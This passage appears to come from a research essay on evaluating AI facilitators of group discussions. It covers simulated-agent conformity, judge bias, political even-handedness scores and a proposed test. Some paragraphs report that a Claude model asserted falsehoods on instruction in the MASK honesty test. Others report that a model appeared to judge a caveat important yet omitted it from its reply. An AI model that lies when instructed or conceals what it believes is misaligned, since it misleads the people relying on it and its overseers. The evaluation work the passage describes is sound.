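The ratings may also be unreliable. On one exercise, GPT-4.1 gave 4.8 out of 5 to a mediator running on GPT-4.1 and 3.9 to one running on o4-mini, although the o4-mini mediator produced slightly more agreement. Human ratings usually matched GPT-4.1's on whether a message was good, middling or poor, so the gap may be real, but a judge from another company would be a better check.

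If a school committee unanimously supports a reading programme, a facilitator that points out the missing comparison group will probably reduce agreement. ProMediate's main measure would then rank that facilitator below one that kept quiet.

### Why simulated groups are poor stand-ins

Human raters found ProMediate's conversations natural, but agents that sound like people may not behave like them. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each AI agent started with one real participant's answer, and the agents then held their own discussions. Shao ran a DeepSeek model in chat and reasoning modes, and repeated the test with the puzzle reworded so that the agents couldn't rely on a memorised answer.

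| | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer | Did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Agents, chat mode | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Agents, chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Agents, reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% | 1% |

The table exaggerates the difference, because a fifth of the people never posted and are counted in the human figures as keeping their last recorded answer. Among the 45 human groups where everyone posted, 51% agreed, compared with 85% of the chat groups and 96% of the reasoning groups that replayed them.

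Only 0.2% of the agents stayed silent, so a simulation like this can't show whether a facilitator is good at drawing out a quiet member. The share of agreements that were wrong also depended heavily on the set-up. It was 54% among people, but among reasoning agents it was about 13% on the familiar puzzle and 75% on the reworded one. A facilitator that objected to every agreement would therefore score badly in the simulation with the familiar puzzle and well in the one with the reworded puzzle.

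Agents also respond to pressure differently than people do. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that reliably solve a task go along with a wrong majority 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for the people in Asch's experiment, but each model conforms most on the tasks that are hardest for it. An agent playing a parent who knows nothing about statistics may resist pressure because the underlying model is good at statistics. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes a debate between people and older models in which the agents changed their views more often than the people. If simulated members are easier to persuade than real ones, a test will overstate both how many mistakes a facilitator corrects and how many sound decisions it ruins.

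Simulated agents may agree too little as well as too much, so developers can't fix this by always correcting for too much agreement. When Shao simulated five groups of students in Japan discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had, though five groups is a tiny sample. Simulations can still catch obvious faults, such as a facilitator that interrupts every few seconds.

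### Judging messages and watching live groups

Developers can test a facilitator without simulated people by having a language model rate the facilitator's messages in recorded human discussions, as Liu and colleagues did for GUIDE. But a rating of one message doesn't show whether the group went on to decide well.

Live groups can show that, at least when the task has a right answer. But in the city and hiring experiments, no group started out favouring the right option, and the participants were strangers who met once over text. Córdova and colleagues note that people who already know one another may respond differently.

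Live tests are fairly cheap. Alsobay and colleagues offered 1,475 people $3.75 each, or about $5,500 in total. The 138 groups in the hiring experiment earned about $1,500 in pay and bonuses. Neither figure includes recruitment fees or researchers' time, but a company that sells a facilitator to thousands of schools could easily afford such a test. Alsobay and colleagues have released their software, so other researchers can test new facilitators with it.

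### Tests of political even-handedness

AI developers also test whether their models treat opposing political views alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending Republican healthcare policy. A Claude model then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also records whether each answer acknowledges other views and whether the tested model refused to answer.

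Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.

The scores depend partly on the judge. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual cases, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gives more weight than GPT-5 to whether both answers are equally substantial and well presented. A facilitator needs the stricter standard, because a slightly more persuasive objection to one side could change a close vote.

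A high score doesn't show that a model would be a fair facilitator. The test measures one answer to one request, mostly about American politics, but a facilitator has to decide whether to speak when nobody has asked. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still question the evidence only when a group leans right.

### A proposed test

Nobody has run the test proposed here. It would give one model four sets of instructions, each based on one of the four views, and compare the groups facilitated under each set with each other and with groups that have no facilitator. The test would vary three things.

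1. **Whether the conclusion is sound.** The researchers invent the facts, so they know the right answer. Some school committees read about a reading trial with a good comparison group and others about one without. Some hidden profiles start members off favouring the wrong option and others the right one.
2. **How the group reached it.** In some groups, members have different evidence and write down their answers before seeing anyone else's. In others, everyone reads the same brochure and sees a confident member's answer first.
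3. **Whether the model privately agrees.** The researchers give the facilitator an accurate or a misleading briefing. They then show the same material to a separate copy of the model and ask what it thinks of the conclusion.

The misleading briefings are meant to create cases in which the facilitator is wrong. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell participants what was false.

| View | If the model privately agrees with the group | If it privately disagrees |
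|---|---|---|
| Help the group agree | Helps word the conclusion | Does the same |
| Keep to process | Runs its usual routine | Does the same |
| Bring out what was missed | Raises missing facts and objections | Does the same, without giving its verdict |
| Say when it disagrees | Raises no objection | States its doubt, more tentatively if members judged independently |

The most revealing cases are those in which the model is wrong. If the model shares the group's mistake, a facilitator that speaks only when it disagrees won't help, but a neutral routine that gets a quiet member to talk might. If the group is right and the model disagrees, saying so could talk the group out of a good decision, while the routine would do little harm beyond taking up time. The results would therefore show how accurate a model has to be before its open disagreement does more good than the routine.

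The researchers would then take five measurements.

| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correct challenges | Share of unsound conclusions that the facilitator challenges |
| False alarms | Share of sound conclusions that it challenges |
| Political consistency | Difference in how often it challenges opposite conclusions that rest on equally good evidence |
| Honesty about its view | Share of its statements about its own view that match its private answer |
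| Effect on decisions | Difference between members' final private votes and those in groups without a facilitator |

The first two measures don't suit a facilitator that asks every group the same questions, because it treats sound and unsound conclusions alike. Its effect on decisions is the fairer test. The researchers should report all five measures separately from how evenly members took part and how much they liked the meeting. This follows Parisi and colleagues' advice to measure outcomes, process and perceptions separately.

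To check political consistency, researchers could use two town councils that each compared local employment before and after a minimum wage rise. One concludes that the rise created jobs and the other that it destroyed them. Neither made a comparison with a town where the wage stayed the same, so the facilitator should raise that flaw with both. If one council had a much better study, the facilitator would be right to treat them differently.

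A test called MASK measures honesty by finding out what a model believes and then checking whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure from a user or its instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than other recent Claude models, mainly because it was more willing to follow instructions to assert falsehoods it considered harmless, such as that the moon landing was fake. For a facilitator, the pressure could be an organiser's instruction to "keep the meeting positive about the programme". If a member asks for the facilitator's opinion and it openly declines to give one, testers should score that separately, since declining isn't lying.

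A model's private answer may be incomplete too. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In some conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out of its reply. A facilitator that did this could notice the missing comparison group and not mention it.

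Researchers could begin much of the test without live groups. Shao used a collection of Wason discussions from 500 human groups, which includes each person's answer before and after the discussion. Researchers could pause a discussion when the group agrees and ask the facilitator what it would post next. But current models solve this puzzle far more often than people do, so researchers would need recordings of groups working on other problems to see what a facilitator does when it is wrong. Only live groups can show how people respond to its messages.

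### How readily should a facilitator object?

Suppose that 100 groups have each reached a conclusion and 30 of them are wrong. The facilitator challenges 80% of the wrong conclusions and 20% of the right ones. Half of the wrong groups it challenges correct themselves, and a quarter of the right groups it challenges abandon their answer. These figures are invented.

The facilitator challenges 24 wrong groups, and 12 of them correct their mistake. It also challenges 14 of the 70 right groups, and an average of 3.5 of them give up their right answer. The net gain is 12 − 3.5 = 8.5 groups.

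Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 groups are wrong and the facilitator behaves as before. It challenges eight of the wrong groups, and four correct themselves. It challenges 18 of the 90 right groups, and 4.5 give up a right answer. The net result is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so this facilitator does slightly more harm than good. At these rates, it breaks even when about 11% of groups are wrong.

A more cautious facilitator might challenge 60% of wrong conclusions and 10% of right ones.

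| Net gain in right answers per 100 groups | 30 groups wrong | 10 groups wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges 80% of wrong and 20% of right conclusions | +8.5 | −0.5 |
| Challenges 60% of wrong and 10% of right conclusions | +7.25 | +0.75 |

The bolder facilitator does better than the cautious one when many groups are wrong and worse when few are. A developer therefore needs some idea of how often the groups a facilitator will serve are wrong before choosing how readily it should object. Laboratory tasks are a poor guide because researchers usually choose ones that people get wrong. If 75 of the 100 groups were wrong, as in Shao's hardest simulation, the bolder facilitator would gain almost 29 right answers. A developer who saw only that result might release a facilitator that harms committees that are usually right.

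A facilitator can use the same figures to decide whether to object in a single meeting. If an objection corrects half of wrong groups and misleads a quarter of right ones, it is worth making when the chance that the group is wrong is above one third. In the earlier example of five independent members who disagreed with an AI, that chance was 35%, just above this threshold, so the AI should object.

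How the facilitator objects matters as much as how often. Suppose it phrased its doubts as questions that members could answer, and only a tenth of the right groups it challenged changed their minds, instead of a quarter. If wrong groups still corrected themselves half the time, the bolder facilitator would gain 4 right answers and lose 1.8, for a net gain of 2.2, even when only 10 groups were wrong.

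Measuring this harm requires many groups that start out right. In the example, the facilitator talks 5% of right groups out of their answer. If a test with 100 such groups found that rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Among 90 right groups, the facilitator would then spoil between about two and ten decisions, compared with the four it corrects in other groups, so the test couldn't show whether the facilitator did more good than harm.
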